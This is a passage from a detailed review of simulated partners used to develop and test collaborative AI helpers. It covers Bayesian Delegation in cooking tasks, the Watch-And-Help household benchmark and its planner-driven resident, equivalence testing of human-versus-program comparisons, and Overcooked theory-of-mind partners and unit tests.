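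Inference seems to be most useful for breaking deadlocks. A common failure without it is that one chef holds a plate, the other holds the lettuce, and neither puts anything down for the other to pick up. With Bayesian Delegation, a chef who infers that the other is about to combine the two can give way. Such deadlocks would be rare but would waste many steps, and the results for the salad in the divided kitchen fit that pattern. Fixed beliefs averaged only 5 steps more than Bayesian Delegation there, but the standard error was three times as large (3.7 against 1.2), which suggests that most runs went well and a few went very badly.

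Inference also mattered more when there were more cooks. With three cooks, agents with fixed beliefs took 6.8 more steps than agents that updated theirs, a gap more than twice its standard error. This makes sense, since the prior may be wrong about each additional cook's plans.

The open kitchen has the fewest obstacles, but the chefs took 54 steps to make a salad there and only 31 in the divided kitchen. In an earlier conference paper on the same method, Wang and colleagues also found the open kitchen the most difficult, and suggested that this was because a chef's movements there are harder to interpret. A chef moving down may be fetching a plate, walking around the other cook towards the food, or getting out of the way. A counter across the room removes most of these possibilities and largely settles who does what. The conference paper tested a simpler prior, based on the distance between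 the two objects in a sub-task. In the divided kitchen, where there was little left to infer, a version without updating did about as well as the full method.

A simulated kitchen can make a helper's goal inference look better or worse than it is. In a layout where an agent's position nearly determines its job, a helper could do well without inferring its partner's goal.

### Unfamiliar partners

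Two copies of the same program have the advantage of sharing a planner, a prior and habits. Wang and colleagues also paired each kind of agent with every other kind to see how they manage without this advantage. These pairings were ad hoc, meaning the agents had no experience with each other.

| Agent | Average steps with the other four kinds |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 48.3 |
| Uniform priors | 48.8 |
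| Fixed beliefs | 50.0 |
| Divide and conquer | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 63.4 |

The standard errors are about 0.8 steps, so Bayesian Delegation and uniform priors are effectively tied. This is partly because they had slightly different partners, and the agent with uniform priors worked with Bayesian Delegation, the best partner available. With the three partners they had in common, their averages were still very close, at 52.1 steps for Bayesian Delegation and 52.9 for uniform priors.

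A good partner can hide an agent's weaknesses. Two agents with uniform priors needed about 50 steps. When one of them worked with a Bayesian Delegation agent instead, the pair needed 36.6, slightly more than two Bayesian Delegation agents needed. The researchers suggest that one agent with a sensible prior may make up for a partner without one.

This is useful in a helper but a problem in a simulated partner. If a Bayesian Delegation chef played the human, a helper with poor priors would score almost as well as a good one, because the chef would adapt to whatever the helper did. This is partly realistic, since real people adapt too, but someone who is tired, distracted or set in their ways may adapt less, and the test would not show how the helper copes with that. A less adaptive simulated partner, such as Greedy, would test the helper differently. Greedy and Bayesian Delegation took 59 steps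 together, compared with 71 for two Greedy cooks.

None of these partners was much like a person. They all had the same list of sub-tasks and the same kind of planner, and differed only in how they chose what to work on. A person might start a sub-task early, do the sub-tasks in an order that isn't one of the shortest routes through the recipe, or stop to wipe the counter.

### What onlookers thought the chefs were doing

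Wang and colleagues recruited 60 people online to judge what the chefs were doing, and kept the 45 whose answers to practice questions showed they understood the task. Participants saw six scenes of two chefs working, each a few steps long. For each possible allocation, such as "the blue chef is plating the tomato" or "both are plating it together", they moved a slider between "not likely at all" and "certainly". Each person made 51 judgements. The researchers scaled each person's answers so that they summed to 1, averaged them across people, and compared the averages with each model's probabilities.

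| Model | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 0.78 |
| Uniform priors | 0.69 |
| Fixed beliefs | 0.69 |
| Divide and conquer | 0.56 |
| Greedy | 0.17 |

A model that starts with a sensible prior and updates it therefore fits people's judgements best. Removing either the prior or the updating worsened the fit equally, whereas in the cooking tests removing the prior was far worse. Inference seems to matter more for judging what the chefs are doing than for cooking quickly.

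In one scene, the chef on the left moves to put a chopped tomato on the counter. It might be passing the tomato over for plating or freeing its hands to chop the lettuce. Within a few steps, passing becomes more probable, and both the people and the model shifted towards that explanation. The model's prior was wrong in this scene, so without updating, its inference would have stayed wrong.

Still, fixed beliefs reached 0.69 without using the chefs' moves as evidence. In a different comparison in the conference paper, a model with even priors and no updating had a correlation of 0.29 with people's answers. Adding a prior based on distance raised it to 0.64, and adding updating as well raised it to 0.73. As with the dot in the maze, a simpler model achieved most of the full model's correlation.

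The gap between 0.69 and 0.78 also comes from only six scenes, and a different six might have widened or closed it. The researchers chose β = 1.3 because it best matched these same answers, so the test was not completely independent of the data, although adjusting only one number leaves little room to force a fit.

In some scenes the model favoured the same allocation as the participants but was much more confident. It may have drawn too strong a conclusion from a few steps. But averaging participants' judgments can also make a group look less certain than its members. If half the participants are sure that the chef is chopping and half are sure that it is plating, the average is 50% for each.

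The participants only watched, so the study supports Bayesian Delegation as a model of how people interpret a division of labour, but does not test whether they would divide the work in the same way themselves. Someone watching two cooks from above has time to consider four allocations, but a cook carrying a plate through a narrow gap may just do the nearest job or wait to see what the other person does.

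### With a robot and a person

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) later put a version of the method in a kitchen with a person, though only briefly. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, they used it as a baseline for a robot that helps prepare one of 30 meals, including stews, smoothies and parfaits. Only the person knows which meal they want. The person and the robot take turns, one action each, and the person goes first.

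The task required large changes to the method. The robot and the person could not share a sub-task or act at the same time, so the researchers removed the parts of the method that handle those cases. The robot chose its actions by looking two turns ahead and favouring moves that fitted the most probable recipe. It mainly had to infer the dish, whereas Wang and colleagues' chefs all know the dish and infer who is doing what.

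In simulation, a program that followed the chosen recipe played the person. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted a move. It took 11.0 more steps with the adapted Bayesian Delegation, but only 0.7 more with the new method that Ghose and colleagues proposed. Since the robot and the simulated person took turns and the person followed the recipe, the robot using Bayesian Delegation wasted roughly three in four of its moves.

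The robot did so badly because many of the recipes begin the same way. Fetching water and salt fits both oatmeal and stew, so the evidence stays weak for a long time, and a robot that acts on its single best guess makes mistakes early. The new method instead looks for actions that would be useful for many recipes, such as fetching a spoon. Once the common jobs are done, the person has to do something distinctive, and the robot can then work out which meal they are making.

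The researchers also tested two meals on a real robot arm, with a team member playing the person. While making a kale and tomato smoothie, the Bayesian Delegation robot poured tomato into a pan instead of the blender and added lettuce. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it fetched tomato, cucumber and onion. It wasted ten steps on each meal, while the new method wasted one on the smoothie and three on the parfait.

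Two meals with a researcher who knew the aim of the study are very weak evidence about how the method works with ordinary people. The simulation is more informative, but it tests an adapted baseline on a problem the original was not built for, and the new method also planned four turns ahead instead of two. It does show fairly clearly that committing to the most probable explanation can hurt performance when several others are still nearly as likely. This was less of a problem in the original kitchens because everyone knew the dish and a wrong guess about who was chopping wasted only a few steps.

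### What people do that the chefs don't

Cooks who know each other may rely on roles, such as one person always working at the stove, or habits, such as walking around the table in the same direction, as well as on each other's last few movements. Wang and colleagues note that such norms and conventions will probably be needed in larger teams, where reasoning about everyone's plans becomes impractical, and in partnerships that last longer than a single dish. A Bayesian Delegation chef can't develop them because it keeps no record of its partner between sub-tasks. Carroll and colleagues' players, by contrast, learned a helper's habits within one game.

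A direct comparison would need pairs of people to make the same three recipes in the same three kitchens. Researchers could then see how often people work separately where the chefs would work together, who gives way in the narrow gap, and whether the pair settles into fixed roles by the third or fourth dish. Recordings of the onion-soup game would cover only part of this, since its single recipe can be divided in far fewer ways than a salad.

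Another difference, which the researchers point out, is that a chef cannot tell when it has finished its own part of a shared sub-task. Suppose the knife is on the far side of the counter, and one chef has to pass over a lettuce and then a tomato. Once the lettuce is on the counter, only the other chef can chop it. The first chef should go and get the tomato, but the shared sub-task stays open until the lettuce is chopped, so the chef may remain assigned to it. It also cannot fetch a plate in advance, as a person probably would, because plating only becomes available once the food is chopped.

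## Watch-And-Help and its simulated resident, 2020–2021

Puig and colleagues released Watch-And-Help in 2020 and presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2021. It has two agents, a simulated resident called Alice and a helper called Bob. Only Alice knows the chore at the start, and Bob has to work out what it is by watching her. In Wang and colleagues' kitchen task, by contrast, all the chefs start with the same recipe.

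### One demonstration, then a new apartment

Each task has two stages. In the Watch stage, Bob sees Alice do the chore once from start to finish. In the Help stage, Alice does the same chore in a different apartment while Bob helps, with both acting at the same time. Because the rooms and object positions have changed, Bob can't copy the movements it saw, and only the goal stays the same. The episode ends as soon as every part of Alice's goal is satisfied, and fails if that hasn't happened within 250 steps.

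A goal contains between two and eight predicates. For an ordinary task, they all come from one of five sets.

| Chore | Objects | Where they must end up |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | Plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses | On the dinner table |
| Put away groceries | Cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine | In the fridge |
| Prepare a meal | A coffee pot and the same seven foods and drinks | On the dinner table |
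| Wash dishes | Plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses | In the dishwasher |
| Read a book | Cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine | On the coffee table, with Alice on the sofa holding a book |

There are 30 possible predicates, counting each pairing of an object with a place, Alice sitting down, and Alice holding the book. The same object can have different destinations in different chores. A wine glass belongs on the table before dinner and in the dishwasher afterwards, so a helper working on the wrong chore can undo Alice's work as well as waste its own time.

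The researchers made 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. The test goals are combinations that do not appear in training, and Bob has to help in two apartments reserved for testing. Each goal in the first test set belongs to a single chore, while each goal in the second mixes two, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes.

Researchers were still using versions of the benchmark in 2026, though the versions test different abilities. *MindZero* (2026) uses one in which the helper has to infer the goal during the chore. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) uses one in which both agents know the goal from the start and can send each other short messages.

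Puig and colleagues scored helpers by success rate, by speedup and by a reward that combines the two:

reward = (1 if the chore is finished, otherwise 0) − 0.004 × (steps taken)

A chore finished in 60 steps earns a reward of 0.76 and a failure earns −1, so a helper can lower the average reward even when the average speedup is positive. Suppose Alice alone finishes ten chores in 60 steps each. With a helper, nine take 40 steps each and the tenth fails. If the failure counts as 250 steps, the average speedup is 0.37, but the average reward drops from 0.76 to 0.66.

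### How Alice decides what to do

Alice's program starts with its goal and a list of the objects in the apartment, but not their locations. For each object, it stores a probability for every possible location, all equal at the start. Suppose a wine glass could be in a drawer, in the fridge, on the counter or in a cabinet, with a probability of 25% each. If Alice opens the cabinet and sees only an apple, the cabinet's probability falls to zero and the other three rise to 33%.

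The program then samples one complete arrangement of the apartment from these probabilities and plans as if it were the real one. If the glass is in the fridge in that arrangement, Alice heads for the fridge. The program keeps the arrangement until Alice sees something that contradicts it, and then resamples the locations of only the objects that turned out to be somewhere else. If it sampled a new arrangement at every step, Alice might change direction each time.

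Alice plans on two levels. The upper level uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to choose which part of the goal to work on. Its options are the unmet predicates that Alice could achieve in the imagined arrangement. It also picks particular objects, so "two plates on the dinner table" becomes two options, one for each plate. MCTS samples many possible futures and favours the first step that leads to the best outcomes.

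The lower level, called regression planning, works backwards from that choice. For the plate to be on the table, Alice must be holding it beside the table. Before that, Alice must have walked over to the plate, opened the cupboard if the plate is inside one, and grabbed it. The search stops when it reaches something Alice can do immediately. Alice does it, looks around, and the program plans again from the beginning. Each round takes 0.05 seconds on average, so the same planner can also control a helper that works with a person in real time, which Bayesian Delegation was far too slow to do.

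Puig and colleagues added a rule that makes Alice close a container after finding nothing useful inside, or after taking out or putting in everything it needs to. They thought this made Alice behave more like a person at home. Without the rule, a planner that only minimizes steps would leave every door open, because no goal in the table requires a closed one. The rule also makes Bob's job harder, since Bob can't see into a closed container.

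Alice has no rationality parameter β. Its mistakes come from wrong guesses about where things are and from its limited search, which designers can adjust by changing how many futures the program samples and how far ahead it looks. These mistakes last longer than the random slips that the softmax rule describes. If Alice wrongly guesses that the glass is in the fridge, it walks all the way there and could mislead a helper, as could the cook who misremembers where the lettuce is.

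Planning for a single imagined arrangement also means that Alice opens a cupboard only when its current guess places something it needs inside, never just to see what is there. A person, by contrast, might check the nearest cupboard first because it's on the way.

Replanning at every step lets Alice respond to what Bob has done. If Alice sees that Bob has put a plate on the table, the program drops that part of the goal and moves on to the next. But it does not predict where Bob is going or infer why Bob moved something. If both need the same fork, Alice may walk to it even though Bob is about to pick it up. In one example from Puig and colleagues' conference talk, Bob took an apple out of a cabinet, and Alice later went back to the cabinet to fetch it because the apple was still inside according to Alice's beliefs.

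### Why they chose a planner

Carroll and colleagues had already trained a simulated partner to imitate recorded players. Puig and colleagues decided against imitation because they thought such a partner would not reliably complete complex tasks when it could see only part of its surroundings.

This concern seems reasonable. In Overcooked, almost everything a player needs to know is on the screen. In an apartment, the right move depends on which cupboards the person has already searched, so two people standing in the same kitchen may need to do different things. An imitation program would need recordings of many such histories, for many goals and in many apartments, while a planner needs only a new goal. The planner therefore makes it easier to produce the large numbers of episodes that Puig Fernández recommends, in the doctoral thesis *VirtualHome* (2023), as a safe way to develop helpers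 before they enter real homes.

The disadvantage is that almost nothing in Alice's behaviour comes from data about people. The designers chose the uniform starting beliefs, the search method and the rule about doors, and then had to check whether Alice behaved like a person.

### Recognising the goal

The neural network that recognises Alice's goal takes in the objects she can see at each moment and their arrangement, combines this information over the whole demonstration, and estimates a count for each of the 30 predicates. The researchers trained it on demonstrations labelled with the true goal, including 5,303 they generated for this purpose.

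Watch-And-Help measured the accuracy of Bob's answer by precision, the share of the answer's predicates that belong to the goal, and recall, the share of the goal's predicates that the answer includes.

| What the network received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The full demonstration | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Only the last moment of the demonstration | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Alice's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
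| The full demonstration of a mixed chore | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Nothing (guessing at random) | 0.08 | 0.09 |

On ordinary chores, Bob rarely missed anything Alice wanted, but he more often added things she didn't want. Watching the whole demonstration rather than only the last view mainly improved recall, probably because the last view leaves out anything in another room or behind a closed door.

The nearly perfect score from Alice's actions reflects how little Alice does that doesn't serve its goal, apart from searching and closing doors. A list of what it put where is almost the same as a description of the goal. A person laying the table might also move yesterday's newspaper and put a mug in the sink. According to Puig and colleagues' code page, a planner generated all the demonstrations. The scores therefore measure how well the network recognises that planner's goals, and they may be a poor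 guide to how well it would recognise a person's.

The network did much worse on mixed chores, which are common in real households, because it had overfitted to the combinations of predicates it saw in training. Those combinations never included both dishes in the dishwasher and food in the fridge.

### Which helpers were useful

Puig and colleagues tried several versions of Bob. The most important differences were which goal it worked towards and whether it planned its actions or had learned to choose them through reinforcement learning.

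| Helper | Goal | What to do next | How to do it | Result beside Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Inferred | Planned | Planned | Useful |
| Planner with the true goal | True | Planned | Planned | Best of the helpers that had to search for objects |
| Planner with a random goal | Random | Planned | Planned | Often made things worse |
| Hybrid | Inferred | Learned | Planned | Useful |
| Fully learned | Inferred | Learned | Learned | No better than random actions |
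| Random actions | None | Random | Random | No significant difference from Alice alone |

The planner with the true goal had a second advantage. It removed Alice's next sub-goal from its own options, so the two rarely did the same job. The gap between this helper and the ordinary planner is therefore larger than what Bob lost by misreading the goal. Bob's planner was also essentially the same program as Alice's, which should make Alice unusually easy to predict. Fern and colleagues' simulated users gave their helper a similar advantage. Nobody tested this version of Bob with people, so it isn't clear how well it would coordinate with a partner who plans differently.

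On mixed chores, the planner with an inferred goal had a speedup of 0.21, enough to cut a 60-step chore to about 50 steps. But Alice succeeded in 95.4% of episodes alone and 88.6% with Bob's help, so the failure rate more than doubled. If the failures come from Bob working towards the wrong goal, a resident might reasonably prefer to work alone, since taking ten extra steps is less annoying than never finishing the chore.

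With a randomly chosen goal unrelated to Alice's, Bob often undid what she had done, even though he was a capable planner. Their goals conflicted in 40% of all episodes and in 65% of those where Alice was putting away groceries or preparing a meal. The rate was probably higher for these two chores because they share items with other chores. All seven foods and drinks in the grocery chore also appear in the meal chore, and five appear in the reading chore, so a random goal will often require Bob to put Alice's food somewhere else.

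A helper that acts at random has no goal that could conflict with Alice's, and it sometimes sped up the chore by accident. When it opened a cupboard, Alice could see what was inside without searching for it. A more capable helper could do this deliberately. In another example from the researchers' talk, Alice was looking for wine, Bob opened the cabinet that contained it, and Alice walked over and took the bottle. Researchers could easily miss such help if they counted only the objects Bob delivered.

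Bob also sometimes got in Alice's way, because these helpers chose what to fetch but left their exact path through a room to the simulator.

### What the learned helpers practised

The hybrid learned which part of the goal to work on, and a planner chose the individual actions. It trained alone first and then beside Alice. According to the code page, the researchers made early training easier by letting it jump straight to a location, and made it walk only in a later stage.

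During training, Bob received 2 points whenever either agent achieved a predicate and lost 0.1 points at every step. Suppose a chore has four predicates and Alice would need 60 steps alone. Ignoring the training method's discount on later rewards, Bob earns 4 × 2 − 60 × 0.1, or 2 points, if it does nothing. If it helps and they finish in 40 steps, it earns 4 points. Sensibly, Bob gains nothing by taking over a job that Alice would have done just as quickly. But Bob also gets 2 points when Alice achieves a predicate while Bob is doing something unrelated, so it can be hard for Bob to learn which of its own actions were useful.

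The fully learned version of Bob used the same learned policy to choose what to do next, but also had to learn how to do it. The researchers trained this second skill in an apartment without Alice, with 100,000 episodes of grabbing objects and another 26,000 of putting them in the right place. Bob usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it where it belonged. This failure is little evidence about Alice as a training partner, because Bob had practised the skill alone.

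The hybrid learned to choose useful jobs, but the published results don't compare it with a version that only practised alone, so it is unclear how much of this came from practising with Alice. It was given Alice's true goal throughout training, so it never practised with a mistaken goal and had no reason to learn that Alice might be correcting a mistake when she moved an object back. In testing, the network gave it a goal at the start, and it pursued that goal until the end.

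Bob could not have learned much about negotiation from Alice, because Alice does not model Bob's intentions. Hesitating or stepping aside to make its plan clear gains Bob nothing unless it changes something in the room. A helper trained only with Alice therefore has little incentive to learn such signals, although people might find them useful.

### Trials with people

Puig and colleagues ran two experiments in which people controlled Alice. They chose 30 test tasks, six for each chore, and gave the players the same view and actions as the program. Players clicked on an object and picked an action from a menu. The researchers told them the exact goal and instructed them to finish as fast as possible. These conditions make the efficiency comparison fair, but they exclude much of what people do at home, such as changing their minds or stopping for a snack.

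In the first experiment, six people did the tasks alone, with two people assigned to each task. They needed slightly fewer steps than the program, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .11).

In the second experiment, 12 people completed 90 trials, each with one of three helpers: the planner with an inferred goal, the hybrid, or the planner with a random goal. The helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the simulated resident. After each trial, participants rated how well the helper knew the goal, how helpful it was and how much they would trust it. Their ratings agreed with the measured performance.

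The matching order is encouraging but not very strong evidence. If all three helpers were equally good, the orders would match by chance one time in six. One helper had a random goal and would probably come last with any sensible partner. The only real uncertainty was the order of the planner and the hybrid, which would match by chance half the time.

These trials probably didn't test whether Bob could recognise a person's goal either. Each test task came with a demonstration by the planner, and the researchers don't mention replacing these with demonstrations by people. A smaller problem is that the speedup figures partly depend on whether the players in the second experiment were naturally faster or slower than the six people in the first, whose solo times served as the baseline.

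Another eight people watched replays of the program or a person doing the chores alone. They rated their agreement that the character behaved like a human with the same goal, from 1 to 5, where 3 was "neutral" and 5 was "strongly agree". The program averaged 3.38 and the human-controlled characters 3.72, and this difference was not significant either (p = .19). Even the human-controlled characters may have averaged below 4 because controlling a character through menus makes anyone look a little odd, which would make the program harder to tell apart from a person.

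According to the raters' comments, people sometimes looked more efficient because they didn't search in unlikely places or keep walking back and forth between rooms. The program occasionally searched rooms in a strange order, which the researchers attribute to its limited planning and the randomness in its guesses. Its uniform starting beliefs probably contribute too, since they make a wine glass equally likely to be anywhere until Alice has looked.

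### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show a match

From these results, Puig and colleagues concluded that working with the program is generally comparable to working with people. But a p-value above .05 only means that the data don't provide strong evidence of a difference. Working with the program may be like working with people, or the study may have been too small or noisy to detect a difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it.

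To show that two things are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first set limits for how large a difference can be before it matters. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and can claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within those limits. The interval is usually 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

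On a five-point scale, people were rated 0.34 points more human-like than the program. The reported test statistic implies a 90% interval from −0.09 to 0.77 for this difference, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with one of about three-quarters of a point. If a half-point difference would matter, the result is inconclusive, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls "undetermined".

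The same calculation works for the other comparisons. The table gives each difference in standard deviations of the differences between paired tasks. Positive numbers mean people were faster, looked more human, or got a better reward with the helper. For the three helpers, this reading of the signs assumes that the researchers subtracted the scores in the same order each time.

| Comparison of people with the program | Reported p | Difference | 90% interval |
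|---|---|---|---|
| Speed when working alone | .11 | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.61 |
| Rated human-likeness | .19 | 0.25 | −0.06 to 0.56 |
| Reward with the planner | .10 | 0.32 | 0.01 to 0.64 |
| Reward with the hybrid | .62 | 0.09 | −0.22 to 0.40 |
| Reward with the random-goal planner | .03 | 0.43 | 0.12 to 0.74 |

Only the hybrid's result supports equivalence if a difference of up to half a standard deviation is acceptable, and none does if the limit is 0.3. All five differences are in the same direction, which looks more like a modest real advantage for people than no difference. But the five results aren't independent, because they use the same 30 tasks and a faster partner raises any helper's reward.

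Testing more tasks and more people would help. According to Lakens's calculations, if the true difference is zero, a paired study needs about 35 tasks to have an 80% chance of ruling out differences of half a standard deviation, and about 96 to rule out differences of 0.3 standard deviations. The tests treat each of the 30 tasks as a separate observation, but six people produced all the solo runs, so one unusually quick player could noticeably change the result.

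The acceptable difference should also depend on what the program is for. A resident that is 10% slower than a person is adequate for finding out which of two helpers is better, as long as it slows both helpers equally, but predicting how many minutes a robot will save in a real kitchen requires a closer match.

### The wine glass

The program and people differed most clearly in how they handled the conflict over the wine glass. Alice had to put the glass and several other objects on the dinner table, while Bob's random goal was to put the glass in the dishwasher.

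The program kept fetching the glass back from the dishwasher, whereas a person left the glass until last and finished within the time limit. The random-goal helper therefore succeeded more often with people, even though the researchers gave it the same random goals in both conditions.

Alice's design suggests why it couldn't escape this loop. When Bob removes the glass, Alice detects only that a predicate is unmet again. It has the glass's exact location but may still have to search for the forks, so fetching the glass probably ranks as the quickest way to make progress. The program stores where objects might be but not how often Bob has undone its work, so it can make the same sensible decision again and again.

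Alice could have finished the chore without a theory of mind by following a simple rule: postpone any job that somebody has undone twice. An Alice that used inverse planning could also have inferred from a few trips to the dishwasher that Bob wanted the glass there, predicted that Bob would keep moving it, and left the glass until last. The episode therefore shows that people adapt in a way that Alice does not, but it doesn't show how they do it.

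Bayesian Delegation might not have solved the problem either, because its chefs assume that everyone is following the same recipe. Putting the glass in the dishwasher would not be on Alice's list of sub-tasks, so Alice would have to interpret Bob's behaviour as an unusual way of laying the table. To recognise the conflict, Alice would need to consider that Bob might be wrong about the goal.

The person's solution also benefited from the experiment's rules, which ended the episode as soon as all the objects were in place, before Bob could take the glass away again. At home, Bob would still be there, and the person would have to correct it, switch it off or guard the glass until dinner. Alice's endless struggle may therefore exaggerate how often a mistaken helper prevents success in the experiment, and the human success rate may understate how annoying the same helper would be at home.

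A helper's wrong goal hurts performance more with Alice than it did with people. This is the main effect on comparisons between helpers, and it could overstate the value of better goal recognition. It probably matters less when Bob's guess is nearly right, since his goal and Alice's then differ on fewer objects. In the human trials, the difference was clearest for the helper with random goals.

The effect on a helper that learns from its partner's corrections could be the opposite. Each time Alice puts the glass back on the table, Bob gets strong evidence that the glass belongs there. Puig and colleagues point out that a better helper could use such corrections to revise its guess, and they later extended the benchmark so that helpers infer the goal during the task. A tactful person may provide less evidence at first. If they leave the glass in the dishwasher and go to look for forks, Bob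 could conclude that the glass belongs in the dishwasher. A helper that has practised only with Alice might expect people to object to a mistake immediately, and become more confident that it was right when they don't.

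## Overcooked partners that model their teammates, 2021–2022

In 2021, two research groups gave simulated cooks some ability to work out what a teammate was doing, an ability the resident in Watch-And-Help lacked. Knott, Carroll and colleagues wanted better partners for training helpers (*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*), while Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp wanted cooks that could coordinate in real time (*Resonating Minds*).

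### A partner with a task list

Knott and colleagues tried to fix a weakness of partners trained to imitate people. Such a partner acts like a person only in situations similar to the recordings it was trained on. One odd move can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is likely to make another. The researchers expected a planner with a theory of mind to act sensibly anywhere in the kitchen.

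At every time step, their partner lists in order of priority the jobs that need doing, such as putting an onion in the pot or delivering a soup. It picks a job and then a move. The table shows the settings that vary across the partner population, with the ranges the researchers chose by hand.

| Setting | What it controls | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Greediness | Chance of taking the top job instead of planning for the whole team | 0 to 1 |
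| Lookahead | How far down the list a team plan goes | 1 to 4 |
| Attention | Chance of allowing for what the helper seems to be doing | 0 to 1 |
| Persistence | Chance of keeping the current goal at each step | 0 to 1 |
| Pausing | Chance of standing still at each step | Within 0.2 of a value fitted to people |
| Thinking | Tendency to wait after finishing a sub-task | 0 to 0.4 |
| Compliance | Chance of stepping aside after a collision | 0 to 1 |
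| Path teamwork | Chance of allowing for the helper when choosing a route | 0 to 1 |
| Rationality parameter β | How reliably it takes the shortest path | 1 to 20 |

The fitted value for pausing averaged 0.6, so a typical partner stands still more than half the time. People pause in the game because they can't think and press keys fast enough to move at every step.

The partner uses a simple rule, not Bayesian inference, to work out what the helper is doing. If the helper is carrying something useful, the partner assumes the helper will finish the job that object is for. If the helper's hands are empty, the partner checks for a useful object in the half of the kitchen the helper is facing and assumes the helper will fetch it. The partner then chooses one of the other jobs for itself.

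This rule ignores the helper's earlier moves and allows for no uncertainty. It treats a helper that happens to be facing the plates the same as one that has been walking towards them for five steps. The partner's β affects only its own moves, not what it infers from the helper's.

The researchers first fitted all the settings to recordings of people playing together, but the resulting partners were too alike. So they chose more varied settings by hand and played several games with the partners to check that they still seemed human. The population covers a wide range of behaviour, but it doesn't show how common each kind of behaviour is among real players.

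### Tests for unusual situations

A helper can have a high average score and still fail badly in rare situations. Knott and colleagues first tried to find such failures by having people play with the helpers, but people varied so much that this would have required huge samples. They switched to unit tests, a software engineering method in which a programmer writes down an unusual case and the correct response.

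They wrote three types of test:

- State tests have the same right answer whoever the partner is. In one, the partner is already holding a plate and the helper is in the best position to fetch an onion for the pot.
- Partner tests depend on how the partner behaves. In one, a stubborn partner is carrying soup to the delivery point and the helper is in the way, so it should move.
- Memory tests are meant to require the helper to remember what its partner has been doing. In one, the partner has stopped playing, and the helper should notice this and deliver the soup itself.

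The researchers also measured each helper's average reward with 20 partners it had not trained with, half imitation and half theory-of-mind. They used four new kitchens, with about 30 recorded games between people in each.

The partners took the same tests:

| Partner | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind partner fitted to people | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
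| Best imitation partner | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The theory-of-mind partner did much better on the tests but earned only slightly more reward. At its most capable setting, it passed 75% of the memory tests, even though it keeps almost no record of the past. Most of these tests therefore don't strictly require memory. A cook that always does the next available job may not need to notice that its partner has left.

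### What helpers gained from these partners

No trained helper scored above 65%, and training with a theory-of-mind partner gave only a limited benefit. Helpers trained with one such partner did better on state tests than helpers trained with one imitation partner, but about the same or worse on the other tests. The two groups earned nearly the same average reward.

Even the advantage on state tests disappeared, on average, when Knott and colleagues had training games begin from a variety of situations in the human recordings, which might include a plate left on a counter or a cook holding the wrong object. They suggest that the theory-of-mind partner had been useful because it led the helper into some of the same situations.

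Carroll and colleagues had similarly suggested that their imitation partner might simply expose the helper to more situations, whether or not it resembles a person, because it moves more randomly than a copy of the helper.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this explanation in *OvercookedV2*. They trained each helper only with copies of itself, but started some games from situations that arose when independently trained helpers played together. In the three kitchens where unfamiliar pairs had struggled, this reduced the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar pairs by 40% to 87%. None of these pairs included a person, but the result suggests that a simulated partner can be useful for training without having a realistic mind.

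Training with 20 imitation partners instead of one improved both test scores and reward. With theory-of-mind partners, a larger group either made no difference or worsened the results. The researchers suspect that these partners were too varied for the helper to learn to work with all of them. But scores rose slowly as the number of theory-of-mind partners increased to 500, which is hard to explain if variety was the only problem.

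Helpers trained with a mixture of ten imitation and ten theory-of-mind partners had about the same test scores as helpers trained with 20 imitation partners, but a higher average reward. The higher reward is limited evidence for theory of mind, because it was measured with the same half-and-half mixture of partners and the whole improvement came from one kitchen with a narrow corridor. In a short conference version, Knott and colleagues call the mixture the most robust option, but the full paper's results don't clearly support that.

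Test scores and reward diverged most for the varied starting situations, which generally raised test scores. Reward did not change for helpers trained with imitation partners, and it fell for those trained with theory-of-mind partners. A researcher looking only at reward would have concluded that varied starts were useless or harmful.

Still, a higher test score doesn't necessarily mean a better helper. The tests don't measure how often each situation would arise with real players, and the researchers wrote some of them after watching helpers play and looking for weaknesses. The tests are useful for finding what a helper can't do, but not for estimating how much that would matter to a person.

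Knott and colleagues also suggested varying the kitchen during training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. When six helpers were tested with 73 people in two kitchens, theirs scored highest, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the other five had. Its training partners had learned by playing with copies of themselves and had no built-in theory of mind.

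### How HAICA's cooks choose what to do

In Pöppel and colleagues' model, HAICA (hierarchical active inference for collaborative agents), cooks use probabilities to infer what a teammate is doing. Active inference is a theory in which an agent acts to reduce uncertainty about its own predictions.

Each cook has two layers of beliefs about itself. The goal layer gives a probability for each soup the cook might be working on, onion or tomato. The intention layer gives a probability for each thing the cook might do next, such as picking up a plate, using a pot, handing something over or waiting. The goal makes some intentions more likely, and the current state of the kitchen makes some impossible. The cook acts on its most probable intention, so it doesn't need instructions about the order of the steps. For example, it won't try to deliver soup until it is holding some.

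The cook infers its partner's intention by computing the move it would make itself under each possible intention. For each intention, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the partner making that exact move. This simplifies inverse planning because the cook needs only its own preferred move for each intention, not the value of every alternative.

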